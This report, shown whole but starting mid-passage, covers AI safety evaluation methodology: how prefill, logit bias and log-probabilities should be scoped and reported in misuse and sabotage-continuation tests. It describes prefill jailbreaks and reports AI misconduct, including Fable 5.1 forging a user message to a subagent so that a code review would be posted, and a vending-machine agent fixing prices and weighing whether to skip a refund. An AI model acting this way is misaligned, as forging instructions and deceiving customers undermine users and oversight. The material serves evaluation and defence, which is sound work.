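Recognition also had little to do with whether models followed the planted text, with a correlation of only 0.08 across the models in the preference experiment. When another model rewrote the planted reasoning in its own style, Claude models became more likely to call it foreign but not consistently more likely to resist it. Resistance depended more on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference. This is somewhat reassuring for continuation tests, because a model that abandons sabotage may simply be returning to its normal behaviour,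 which is what the tester wants to measure.

The testing software can also reveal that text was planted. Inspect, a program that the UK AI Security Institute developed for running evaluations, inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a sign that the messages weren't its own, and removing them substantially changed the results. Models can also mistake their own text for planted text. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything in one set of coding transcripts, including most of its own successful work.

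Planted text can affect a model even when nobody asks about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the uncertainty of a model's next-token predictions using entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero when the model assigns all the probability to one next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Five open-weight models processed one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was largest in models with about 70 billion parameters. It was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and in a base model.

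In another experiment, the user asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, and the researchers prefilled its answer with "Haggis is". The model was less certain about the next few hundred tokens than when the user had asked for haggis. When the researchers asked whether someone had prefilled the answer, the model often answered correctly. G. and Lindsey conclude that a model's behaviour after a prefill differs from its natural behaviour. Their prompts were simple and their models were much weaker than the leading ones, but the effect of size suggests that the problem may persist in stronger models.

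For these reasons, the 14% for Mythos 5 does not precisely measure how often it would continue its own sabotage. The true rate is higher if the model recognised the history as foreign and rejected it, and may be lower if it took the history as a role it was supposed to play. Log-probabilities could show which planted passages the model would have been least likely to write, and the tester could then rewrite them.

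### What outside researchers lose

Researchers without special access can send a current Claude model an invented conversation, but they can't make it finish an incomplete reply, give it invented reasoning or read its token probabilities. They can do all of this with open-weight models, but the results may not apply to the closed models they are most concerned about.

Restricted access already limits what the public knows. Wang and colleagues could run their preference experiment only on models that accepted prefill. They found 22 through OpenRouter and kept eight after excluding those with too few stable preferences. G. and Lindsey needed access to model internals, so they used open-weight models. The developer of Mythos 5 published the model's continuation results as a short summary in its system card. An outside researcher who suspects that the 14% depends on the style of the histories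 can't repeat the test under the same conditions.

Anthropic has reasonable grounds to withhold these tools from ordinary customers, since prefill makes jailbreaks easier and log-probabilities can help competitors copy a model. Giving the tools only to trusted evaluators avoids most of that risk, but the developer then decides which evaluators to trust and can reverse that decision later.

That happened in September 2026, when Anthropic reportedly declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before its release. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). A year earlier, Anthropic had said it gave government researchers models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations. Later in September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic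 could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get new models from either company.

The British government said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic, and in October Anthropic published its analysis of the hacking incident alongside an independent report. But the institute couldn't run its continuation test on Mythos 5.1 before release, when a bad result might still have led to changes. Ticong reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement, but on a different test, so it doesn't show whether the new model is also less likely to continue sabotage.

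## Does a low-level control belong in the tested deployment space?

Whether a low-level control belongs in the tested deployment space depends on the purpose of the test. A misuse test measures how often someone who wants harmful output gets it, so it should include any control that this person can use and that changes the output. A test of self-initiated misbehaviour measures how often the model misbehaves when nobody is trying to make it. Prefilling the start of the misbehaviour does part of what the model would otherwise have to do on its own, so prefilled runs need a separate rate.

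### Settings that an attacker can choose

If an API accepts a setting, some customer can send it, and an attacker will send whichever setting works best. Write C for the set of configurations that customers can reach. For misuse, the relevant figure is the highest rate in the set:

R(C) = max P(harmful answer | c), over all c in C

Leaving a setting out can lower this maximum but can't raise it, so an omission can only make the model look safer. Including a setting that turns out to be harmless only adds extra runs. The error from an omission can be large, as it is for GPT-OSS-120B. An attacker who runs the model would skip its reasoning stage, so the 25% success rate with reasoning is of little use as a measure of misuse.

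No test can cover every setting. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 sent the model around 100,000 requests, and Anthropic said this was so many fewer than in a full deployment that the audit was bound to miss some very rare failures. Including prefill in a test therefore means trying a varied selection of openings.

The maximum is also the right figure only if someone is looking for the worst setting. Nobody does that in an ordinary coding session, so the fact that a customer could send a prefill is weak evidence about how often the model would sabotage the code. Whether ordinary use ever produces something like a prefill matters more.

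### Prefills that nobody intended

A low-level control sometimes belongs in the tested deployment space because software can use it by accident. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity describes sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 that ran normally for several turns and then failed with the error for unsupported prefill. The user suspects that Antigravity had left an assistant message at the end of the conversation. In *[Bug] HTTP 400 Error when creating files using the Claude model*, another user could chat with Claude but got the same error when creating a file. If that explanation is right in both cases, the software was asking the model to continue from assistant text without any user choosing this. A model that still accepted prefill would have continued from that text without an error.

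Complete earlier turns that the model didn't write are probably much more common. OpenRouter lists several edits that can trip Anthropic's check on reasoning, including adding or removing messages and summarising the conversation in place. Software summarises long sessions to save space, and the model then continues from the summary instead of its own words. Conversations also pass from one model to another. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 can read the reasoning of earlier Claude models, so a customer can upgrade mid-task and have the new model build on the old one's decisions. The switch can also be automatic, as when a safeguard on Fable 5 hands a request to an Opus model.

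Models can also put false text into each other's histories. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a session in which Fable 5.1 was directing subagents, AI agents that handle parts of a task. One subagent refused to post a code review because the user hadn't ordered it directly. Fable 5.1 then started another subagent with a message in the user's name, which claimed that the user had written the review and wanted it posted. The user had typed only "post". An automatic permission check blocked the command. Anthropic found this kind of behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. The false message put the second subagent in much the same position as a model in a test with planted turns, though it wasn't a prefill because it was in the user's voice.

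Most unplanned histories are harmless. A summary of a coding session, for example, rarely records sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute thinks one way a model might still start misbehaving is conditional misalignment, in which a particular context changes the persona the model adopts.

Less dramatic bad starts do occur, as in the coding sessions that Anthropic replayed. Anthropic called this kind of destructive behaviour rare and said it flagged 1–2% of sessions. At that rate, a company running 1,000 sessions a day would have 10 to 20 in which a model had done something destructive and could either stop or carry on.

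This is a good reason to use full-turn prefill when testing ordinary behaviour, provided that the histories resemble real ones. Replaying old sessions only partly ensures that resemblance. Anthropic does it sparingly, partly because an older model's transcript differs from what a newer model would have written. The case for partial-turn prefill is weaker, because it seems to arise mainly through software faults, and the newest Claude models reject it except in some retries after a refusal.

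### Whose behaviour does a prefilled run measure?

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email and starts the model's reply with "Subject: Your account has been suspended". If the model completes the email, the result shows that the model is susceptible to being led. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues define a propensity as a systematic tendency to produce a behaviour, and here the user produced the first part of the behaviour by writing the subject line.

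An evaluator with access to the model's scores can estimate how much the user contributed from the total log-probability of the prefilled tokens. If the total is −2, the model would have opened that way about 14% of the time, and the prefill only saved the tester some sampling. If it is −20, the model would have done so about once in 500 million replies, so the continuation is very weak evidence about what the model does without the prefill.

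Testers already count some behaviour that other people's words provoke. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business under instructions to do whatever it took to maximise profits. The model tried to fix prices with competitors. It also told a customer that a $3.50 refund was coming, then reasoned about whether to skip the payment. Anthropic noted that the instructions were unusually direct but still treated the results as a concern and warned developers to be careful with such wording.

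The model in the vending-machine test took every wrong step itself, whereas a caller who prefills misbehaviour takes the first step for the model. The objection is therefore sound if the test is meant to measure how often a model starts to misbehave.

Stopping after a bad start is a separate tendency that is also worth measuring. In the institute's continuation test, Mythos 5 continued sabotage far more often than Opus 4.8 in both June and July, and a difference that repeats like this looks systematic. It also matters in practice, because an agent that stops after deleting the wrong files will do less damage than one that keeps going.

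A model can also be too ready to stop, so this is probably one of the propensities for which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues would look for an ideal band. A model that dropped every task with an unfamiliar history would be useless after a summary or a change of model. Continuation tests should include some harmless histories that the model should continue, because a model that abandons harmless tasks as often as harmful ones has not shown good judgement about either.

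Responsibility becomes harder to assign later in a session. If a model completes the phishing email and an hour later lies to the same user about unrelated work, the user wrote none of the lie but may have created the conditions for it. Anthropic lists such cases among the gaps in its September audit, which mostly used jailbreaks to look for misuse and did not examine subtler changes in a model's alignment afterwards.

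None of this matters much in a misuse test, because someone who obtains working instructions for a weapon has them regardless of who wrote the first line. The tester only needs to exclude the prefill from the score, as Struppek and colleagues did by hiding it from their judges.

### Does it matter that few customers use these controls?

The evidence on how many people use prefill is mostly anecdotal, and some of it suggests that people can use it without knowing. The user in *Discourse AI* whose chatbot stopped working had to ask others what the error meant. The user who couldn't create files learned from the error logs that the software relied on prefill. Software makers often choose these settings for their customers, so prefill may affect many more people than have heard of it, but a handful of bug reports isn't enough to estimate how many.

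Even a very rarely used setting matters for misuse. If one request in a million contained a harmful prefill, a service that handled a billion requests would receive 1,000 such requests. The people sending them would have chosen prefill because it works.

A better objection to mixing prefilled runs into an ordinary misbehaviour rate is that prefill is rare in practice. Readers would take that rate as the risk in a typical session, and a few hundred prefilled runs could dominate it. Reporting the prefilled runs separately avoids this and keeps the information.

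### Can a red line include prefill if almost every model fails?

Nearly every open-weight model that Struppek and colleagues tested failed when an attacker could use every type of prefill in the study. A red line of 1% under those conditions would fail all of these models, so it would not help a buyer or regulator choose between them.

A formula from educational testing, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues build on, shows when this happens. Adapted to misbehaviour, it is

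P(misbehaviour) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's susceptibility, and b is the susceptibility at which a model would misbehave half the time in this test. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the misbehavior rate changes around that point. The table compares two imaginary models with susceptibilities of 0 and 1, using a = 1.

| Test | b | Less susceptible model | More susceptible model |
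|---|---|---|---|
| Many strong prefills | −5 | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| One moderate prefill | 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| No prefill | 9 | 0.01% | 0.03% |

In 300 runs with a strong prefill, the two models would misbehave about 298 and 299 times. Without prefill, probably neither would misbehave. Only the moderate prefill separates them clearly, with about 113 cases against 187. So a test can be too mild or too harsh to distinguish models, and adding some prefill to a mild test can make it more informative.

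The real results also look more varied for a single kind of prefill. Across six large models, Struppek and colleagues found that a prefill with a made-up scholarly reference succeeded on 30% to 92% of requests. Another, which made the reply look like the continuation of instructions already under way, succeeded on 12% to 96%. The models fail almost uniformly largely because a request counts as a failure if any of 115 attempts works.

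Closed models also still differ in their susceptibility to full-turn prefill. In September, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly more susceptible than Opus 5, but less so than Mythos 5 or Sonnet 5. The score excludes partial-turn prefill because customers can't use it, but it now includes some investigations in which the investigator wrote the model's private thinking as well as its visible replies. Customers can't write that thinking either, so the score may overstate what they could achieve with invented replies.

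Even if every model failed, that would be worth knowing, since a red line is supposed to mark what is unacceptable, not to rank products. Developers might ignore a line that no model could meet. That risk is a reason to choose the prefills and the threshold carefully, but a poor reason to leave prefill out.

### What remains after a provider withdraws prefill

Once an API rejects unfinished replies, ordinary customers can no longer prefill the model, so a misuse rate for those customers should exclude prefill. But the model itself hasn't changed, and some people may still be able to prefill it, as Anthropic's automated investigators could with Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes partial-turn prefill as "not generally available to external users", which allows for exceptions. Anyone who stole the model's parameters would have full control over it. Customers can still prefill Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5,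 so those models need separate results.

A provider can also restore a control, as OpenAI did with log-probabilities on some models. A developer that has already tested a model with partial-turn prefill should keep the results, because they will apply again if access returns.

Customers also have substitutes for prefill. Anthropic's *Migration guide* advises users of Fable 5.1 to put instructions in the system prompt instead. A customer might write "Begin your reply with an opening brace", and software could convert an old prefill into such an instruction automatically. The model must then write the opening itself, so the opening is no longer guaranteed. The hypothetical model from earlier misbehaves in 60% of runs that begin with a certain token and in none of the others. If an instruction gets it to write that token 5% of the time, its misbehaviour rate is 3%, assuming that the instruction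 has no other effect. If the opening is a brace before some JSON, the model should write it nearly every time, and the instruction works almost as well as prefill. If the opening is an agreement to help with a weapon, safety training should make the model much less likely to write it. Customers also can't turn thinking off on Fable 5.1, so the model may reason about the instruction before it writes anything.

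Opus 4.5 accepts both prefills and instructions, so a tester could use it to measure how much protection removing prefill gives. The tester would send the same opening once as a prefill and once as an instruction, with thinking off both times. A newer model might respond differently.

How well full-turn prefill substitutes for partial-turn prefill probably depends on the task. After a full prefilled turn, the model gets a fresh chance to refuse, which matters a great deal if the attacker wants one dangerous answer. In a long agentic task, each action usually starts a new turn anyway, and the caller can invent fifty turns of earlier misbehaviour instead of half a sentence, so withdrawing partial-turn prefill may change little.

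The closest substitute for prefill may be a structured output schema that forces the first sentence. Testers should try this before they assume that customers can no longer dictate how a response begins.

Developers of open-weight models can't withdraw anything from people who already have a copy. Those people can also retrain the model or edit out its refusals. If a test included every possible modification, nearly all open-weight models would look equally bad. Testers can draw a workable boundary by keeping the parameters fixed. Prefill, logit bias and sampling settings then fall inside the deployment space, while retraining and editing produce a different model that needs a separate test.

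Prefill is worth including in such a test because it sometimes gives an attacker better answers than editing the model does. Struppek and colleagues used another model to compare the best harmful answers from each method. Prefilled answers won 86.9% of the comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B, while answers from the edited versions won 85.8% and 92.2% for the two Qwen3-Next models. A tester who tried only one method would underestimate the risk from some models.

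### Logit bias and log-probabilities

Logit bias changes the output, so it belongs in misuse tests wherever an API accepts it, as OpenAI's does for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. There is little evidence that it can jailbreak current models, but testers can easily check, for example by making a model's usual refusal words less likely.

A customer could also weaken refusals by accident. Suppose a shop bans "sorry" and "unfortunately" from its chatbot to keep the tone cheerful. If the model normally opens its refusals with those words, it will have to decline in other words when a shopper asks for another shopper's address. It may do so without difficulty, but a tester would have to run the model with the ban in place to find out.

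Evaluators have less reason to use logit bias than prefill when testing for self-initiated misbehaviour. Resuming or summarising a session can introduce text that the model didn't write, but it doesn't change the model's token scores. An evaluator might still use logit bias to make a rare behaviour easier to study, as long as they don't count the results in the behaviour's ordinary rate.

Log-probabilities don't change the output, so reading them doesn't create another configuration to test.

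Log-probabilities can help an attacker find a better prompt. Suppose a small change of wording raises the probability of an agreeable first word from 0.001% to 0.01%. If the API lists that word among its candidates, the attacker can see the tenfold improvement after two requests. Without log-probabilities, the attacker would expect to see the word only once in 100,000 replies to the first prompt and once in 10,000 replies to the second. If real attackers would have log-probabilities, misuse testers should therefore have them too while searching for prompts. The testers can then measure how often those prompts succeed in ordinary runs. Withdrawing log-probabilities slows the search but doesn't disable prompts that attackers have already found.

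The table gives the resulting verdict for each control.

| Control | Who can reach it | Changes output? | Misuse tests | Tests of self-initiated misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-turn prefill, where the API accepts it | Any API customer | Yes | Include | Report separately, as a rate of carrying on |
| Partial-turn prefill, after withdrawal | Developer's staff and perhaps selected testers | Yes | Leave out of the customer rate, but test substitutes and report insider access separately | Report separately, as a rate of carrying on |
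| Full-turn prefill | Any API customer, and ordinary software can produce it | Yes | Include | Report separately, using harmless histories as well as harmful ones |
| Logit bias | Customers of some models | Yes | Include where the API accepts it | Leave out of the ordinary rate |
| Log-probabilities | Customers of some models and selected testers | No | Allow during the search for prompts | Use only as a measuring tool |
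| Any of these on an open-weight model | Anyone who runs the model | Yes, except log-probabilities | Include prefill and logit bias, and allow log-probabilities during the search | Same as for each control above |

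## How should an evaluator set the scope and report the rates?

An evaluator should sort configurations by who can use them, test each group and publish its misbehaviour rate separately. Existing rules leave most of these choices open. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't mention prefill or logit bias, and neither do the main parts of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks.

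### What the code and the company frameworks require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. Developers who sign it commit to evaluating propensities as well as capabilities, and to estimating both the probability and the severity of harm. They also define risk tiers for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and developers may add propensities. A developer could include a maximum misbehaviour rate in a tier but doesn't have to.

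Signing the code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive proof that a developer complies with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to demand information or recall a model was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

As mentioned earlier, the code's appendix on evaluations, which appears in full in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says tests must match both what misusers can do and how the developer expects people to use the model. To judge expected use, developers have to consider the software they plan to build around the model and, where they know of it, the software that people already use with similar models. Prefill could come into scope indirectly this way. If a popular coding tool prefills replies, prefill is part of the expected use, even if few of the tool's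 users have heard of it.

The code also lists "affordances" among the sources of risk, which cover model configurations and the way a developer releases a model. An evaluator could reasonably include API controls in this category, but none of the code's thirteen examples mentions them. Under the code, developers should give evaluators access to logits where appropriate, but it doesn't discuss what customers might do with them.

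Signatories must report to the EU's AI Office how they drew out the model's behaviour and how scores compare across test settings. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would probably not reveal a prefill that appeared in one run in a thousand, so the description of the settings matters more.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 commits the company to reporting on its models' risks every three to six months. Where companies rely heavily on AI in high-stakes work, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models won't carry out catastrophic sabotage. As risks grow, it expects that argument to include evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. The policy sets no maximum rate for such behaviour,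 and its main text doesn't mention prefill, logit bias or log-probabilities.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the EU code and a Californian law, sorts models into risk tiers mainly by what they can do. The lowest tier for loss of control includes models that deceive "in narrow, highly prompted scenarios", which might include prefilled tests, but the framework's sections on risk assessment don't mention prefill, logit bias or log-probabilities. OpenAI treats the capabilities it finds in a single round of testing as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. It makes sense to treat misuse rates as lower bounds too, because an evaluator who tries twenty prefills may have missed a more effective one.

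OpenAI's rules may soon change. When OpenAI (2026) published this framework in May, it said that the older *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for managing its most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. In September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was also working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. A safety case would be a natural place to state which API controls a test covered.

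### Listing and grouping the configurations

The evaluator should first list the controls that each endpoint accepts. An endpoint is an address to which software sends requests, and one model may have several, including those run by its developer, large cloud providers and resellers. Documentation is a useful start but is sometimes unclear or out of date, so the evaluator should also test each control on each endpoint with a harmless request. The API may apply the control, reject it, or accept the request but ignore the control. The list should include the date, the exact model version, the reasoning setting and anything about the account that affects access.

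Each endpoint needs its own entry because a model's measured behaviour can change with the route used to reach it. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a set of 18 dilemmas, each with two answers labelled A and B. They ran each dilemma 40 times and swapped the labels in half the runs. If the model mostly chose the same letter under both orders, they counted the dilemma as "locked", since the model seemed to be choosing a letter rather than an answer.

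| Route to Claude Opus 4.8 | Locked dilemmas, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Subscription client | 11 |
| API, reasoning off | 7 |
| API, reasoning on | 4 |

A model that picked letters at random would lock about six dilemmas by chance, so only the first result is clear evidence of a habit. In one dilemma, the model answered B in all 40 runs through the subscription client. Averaging over both label orders, as is usual, would have made this look like perfectly balanced judgement. Reasoning was off in both of the first two rows, so it can't explain the difference between them. In a separate experiment, Won and colleagues found that a system prompt like the ones agent software adds was enough to change a model's answers. The test was small, in Korean and about values rather than misbehaviour, but it shows that the name "Claude Opus 4.8" doesn't fully describe what someone tested.

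Once the list is complete, the evaluator can sort the configurations into four groups.

| Group | What belongs in it | What its rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| Default use | The settings that ordinary products and customers use, with realistic conversation histories | Typical sessions |
| Customer-settable | Every other setting that the API accepts from an ordinary customer | What a customer could make the model do |
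| Restricted access | Controls available only to staff or selected testers | Insider misuse, and how the model continues after a bad start |
| Full control of the weights | Every setting available to someone who runs the model, with its parameters unchanged | What anyone with a copy could make the model do |

Each configuration goes in the first group that fits. Partial-turn prefill is customer-settable on Claude Opus 4.5 and restricted on Opus 4.6. On GPT-OSS, which anyone can download, it belongs in the last group unless a hosted service also offers it. The same request can therefore count towards different rates for different models, so a comparison between models should match configurations as well as group names.

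A single average across models and sampling settings can hide large differences. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 combinations of models and sampling settings on harmful requests in ten languages. Within the Grok family, the share of unsafe replies ranged from 5.3% for one reasoning model at a low temperature to 28.1% for a non-reasoning model at a high temperature.

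### One model, two very different rates

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 0.01% of default sessions and in 40% of sessions where the customer uses a partial-turn prefill. Prefill accounts for 0.1% of sessions, and the red line is a misbehaviour rate of 0.1%.

To get the weighted rate, multiply each group's rate p by its share of use w and add the results:

weighted rate = Σ w · p = 0.999 × 0.01% + 0.001 × 40% ≈ 0.05%

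The model passes because its overall rate is about half the red line. In a million sessions, it would misbehave about 500 times, and about 400 of those would involve prefill. But its worst configuration has a rate of 40%, which is 400 times the red line. Both rates are correct, so whoever sets the red line has to specify which one it applies to.

The weighted rate suits a limit on frequency, where total harm matters and no single case is disastrous. For example, a developer may reasonably want to know how often, across all sessions, a model flatters users or exaggerates how much work it has finished. The worst-configuration rate suits a limit on severity, where even one success could be unacceptable. If a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon under one setting, the risk may be unacceptable even if most customers never use that setting. The harms that OpenAI's framework covers,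 for example, include single incidents that could kill more than 50 people.

The weighted rate is also unreliable for misuse because the shares can change. If attackers learn that prefill works, more of them will use it. Let L be the limit, p₀ the default rate and p₁ the prefilled rate. The weighted rate reaches the limit when prefill's share of use is

w* = (L − p₀) / (p₁ − p₀) = (0.1% − 0.01%) / (40% − 0.01%) ≈ 0.23%

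Prefill use would only have to rise from one session in 1,000 to about one in 440 for the same model to fail.

Developers rarely publish usage shares, so an outside evaluator usually can't calculate the weighted rate, but can still publish this break-even share. The developer could then check its records and say whether prefill is below 0.23% of use, without revealing the exact figure. Both sides need to measure use in the same unit as the misbehaviour rate. If that rate is per session, a share of requests would be misleading, because one long session can contain hundreds of requests.

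To estimate the weighted rate, the evaluator also needs to test prefills like the ones customers send. Most of these are probably harmless, such as an opening brace for JSON. If the 40% came from prefills chosen to cause trouble, applying it to every prefilled session would make the weighted rate far too high. The evaluator should measure hostile prefills separately and use that rate for the worst case.

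### How many runs each group needs

If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean result, at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

No failures in 3,000 runs therefore means that the true rate is probably below about 0.1%. That isn't enough to show that the invented model stays under a red line of 0.1%, because prefilled sessions already contribute 0.04 percentage points to its weighted rate. The evaluator has to show that default sessions contribute less than the remaining 0.06 points.

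The table shows how many default runs that would take, assuming the true default rate is 0.01% and the evaluator already knows the prefilled rate and the share of use that is prefilled.

| Default runs | Most failures that still show a pass | Chance that this model gets a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Even zero is too many | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 74% |
| 20,000 | 6 | Over 99% |

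With 5,000 runs, a model whose true rate is below the threshold would still fail the test about two times in five by chance. The evaluator should choose the number of runs before starting, because adding runs until the result looks good will pass too many models.

These figures assume independent runs. If the evaluator runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, the 3,000 results will tend to cluster by scenario, because a scenario that produces the behavior once will probably produce it again. A common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 275 independent ones. For the same total number of runs, using more scenarios with fewer repeats usually gives a better estimate.

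The prefilled group needs far fewer runs than the default group to estimate its rate. With 300 runs and 120 failures, the 95% interval is roughly 35% to 46%, which is enough to show that the model exceeds a limit of 0.1%. If the only aim is a precise weighted rate, the evaluator should divide the runs in proportion to w√(p(1 − p)), where w is each group's weight and p is its failure rate. For this model, that is about twenty default runs for every prefilled one.

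Looking for the worst prefill is a different task and needs its own runs. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty prefills 50 times each, and every one has a true rate of 40%. The highest measured rate will probably be about 53%, by chance. To avoid overstating the rate, the evaluator should pick the prefill with the highest rate in the first runs and then measure it again on new ones.

A report on the invented model might look like this:

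| Group | Configuration | Failures / runs | Rate | 95% upper bound | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default use | Developer's API, ordinary settings | 2 / 20,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 99.9% |
| Customer-settable | Partial-turn prefill, ordinary openings | 120 / 300 | 40% | 45% | 0.1% |
| Customer-settable | Logit bias | API rejects it | – | – | – |
| Restricted access | Log-probabilities | Not tested | – | – | – |
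| Full control of the weights | All settings | Not tested, weights not public | – | – | – |

If both rates were at their upper bounds, the weighted rate would be about 0.08%, still below the threshold. The break-even share would fall from 0.23% to about 0.15%, and a careful evaluator would report both figures. The empty rows also let a reader distinguish a control that the API rejects from one that nobody tried.

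### When the software runs a different test

A prefill test can produce a reassuring result even if no prefill reaches the model. Newer Claude models reject prefilled requests with an error message, and test software that checks only for harmful text may record that error as a safe refusal. An evaluator who sent 300 prefilled requests would then report a misbehaviour rate of 0%, when the correct result is that the API doesn't accept prefill. A partial failure is harder to notice because the resulting rate can look plausible. If half the requests go to an endpoint that rejects prefill, for example, a true rate of 40% becomes 20%.

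Zhang and colleagues handled invalid and missing replies well. Their judge gave these replies a separate score, and the researchers treated them as missing data instead of safe answers. In a follow-up on a second set of requests, they left out eight Gemini configurations because of API errors and reported the omission.

Only 0.7% of replies in their main dataset were invalid or missing. That hardly matters when unsafe replies make up several percent of the total, but it is seven times a red line of 0.1%. If an evaluator sees no misbehaviour in 10,000 runs but 70 of them ended in errors, the rate across all 10,000 runs could be anywhere from zero to 0.7%, depending on what the model would have done in those 70. Leaving them out is safe only if errors are unrelated to misbehaviour, which may not be true if, for instance, a content filter returns an error when a reply looks dangerous. The evaluator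 should rerun failed requests where possible and publish the number that still failed.

Some software changes the request to prevent an error. Agno's fix for Claude, described earlier, turns a partial-turn prefill into a full-turn one. Before that fix, some requests failed silently, so an evaluator could have gone from missing data to data about the wrong configuration just by updating the software.

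ProAndMax's *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* describes another tool, which removes the prefill and adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to begin with that exact text. A developer installs it by changing one line of code and leaves the rest as it was. ProAndMax says that the output also stays the same, which may be true for an opening brace but not for a harmful opening. An evaluator who inherited this code could see a prefill in the test script and not realise that the model had received an instruction instead.

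The evaluator can catch these problems by saving the request that reaches the provider, along with the raw response. It also helps to run a harmless check at the start of each batch, such as asking for three fruits and prefilling "Apples, pears and". A model that receives this as an unfinished reply will normally continue with a word such as "plums". If it starts a new sentence or writes out "Apples, pears and" itself, the software has probably changed the request. To check logit bias, the evaluator can strongly favour an unusual but harmless word and see whether it appears.

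Scoring can go wrong even when the request is right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored the same model outputs on a set of mathematics problems with two different answer-extraction filters and reported accuracies of 23.2% and 56.6%. Won and colleagues also recorded a fault in their answer-reading software that made a model look undecided when it wasn't. For a misbehaviour test, the evaluator should read a sample of replies from every group, including those marked safe, and keep all the replies so that others can rescore them.

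### Retesting after an API change

Grouping the configurations makes many API changes easy to handle. If the provider of the invented model stopped accepting prefill, the evaluator would move the 40% result from the customer-settable group to the restricted one, and the weighted rate for customers would fall from 0.05% to about 0.01%. The evaluator wouldn't need to repeat the prefilled runs, but would still need to test substitutes for prefill, such as structured outputs.

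An evaluator needs to run the tests again when a change affects what the model receives or how it responds. Examples include a new default reasoning setting, a new model version under the same name, and a client update that rewrites the system prompt. Repeating the harmless checks every week costs very little and can detect many of these changes.

The existing rules don't make clear when a developer has to retest. Under the EU code, signatories update their report to the AI Office if a material change in the model's affordances, or in how people use it, seriously weakens their case that the risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they have to finish the update before releasing that change. Switching prefill back on could qualify as a change in affordances, but whether it counts as a change to the model is less clear. Anthropic publishes extra risk analyses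 between its regular reports when a new model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks, but API changes aren't listed as triggers. An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by stating in the original report which API changes would make the results out of date.

After a retest, finding no significant difference doesn't prove that nothing changed, because the test may have been too small to detect it. Singh recommends choosing in advance the largest difference that would be acceptable, m, and then testing whether the real difference is smaller than that. If the evaluator runs the same scenarios before and after the change, and the outcome differs in a share d of them, the number of scenarios needed is about

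n = (1.645 + 1.282)² · d / m²

If the invented model's prefilled group had a rate of 40% in both tests, about 48% of scenarios would produce different outcomes by chance alone. With no real difference between the tests, an evaluator would need about 1,645 scenarios to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the rate had moved by less than five percentage points. Repeating the original 300 runs therefore wouldn't be enough.
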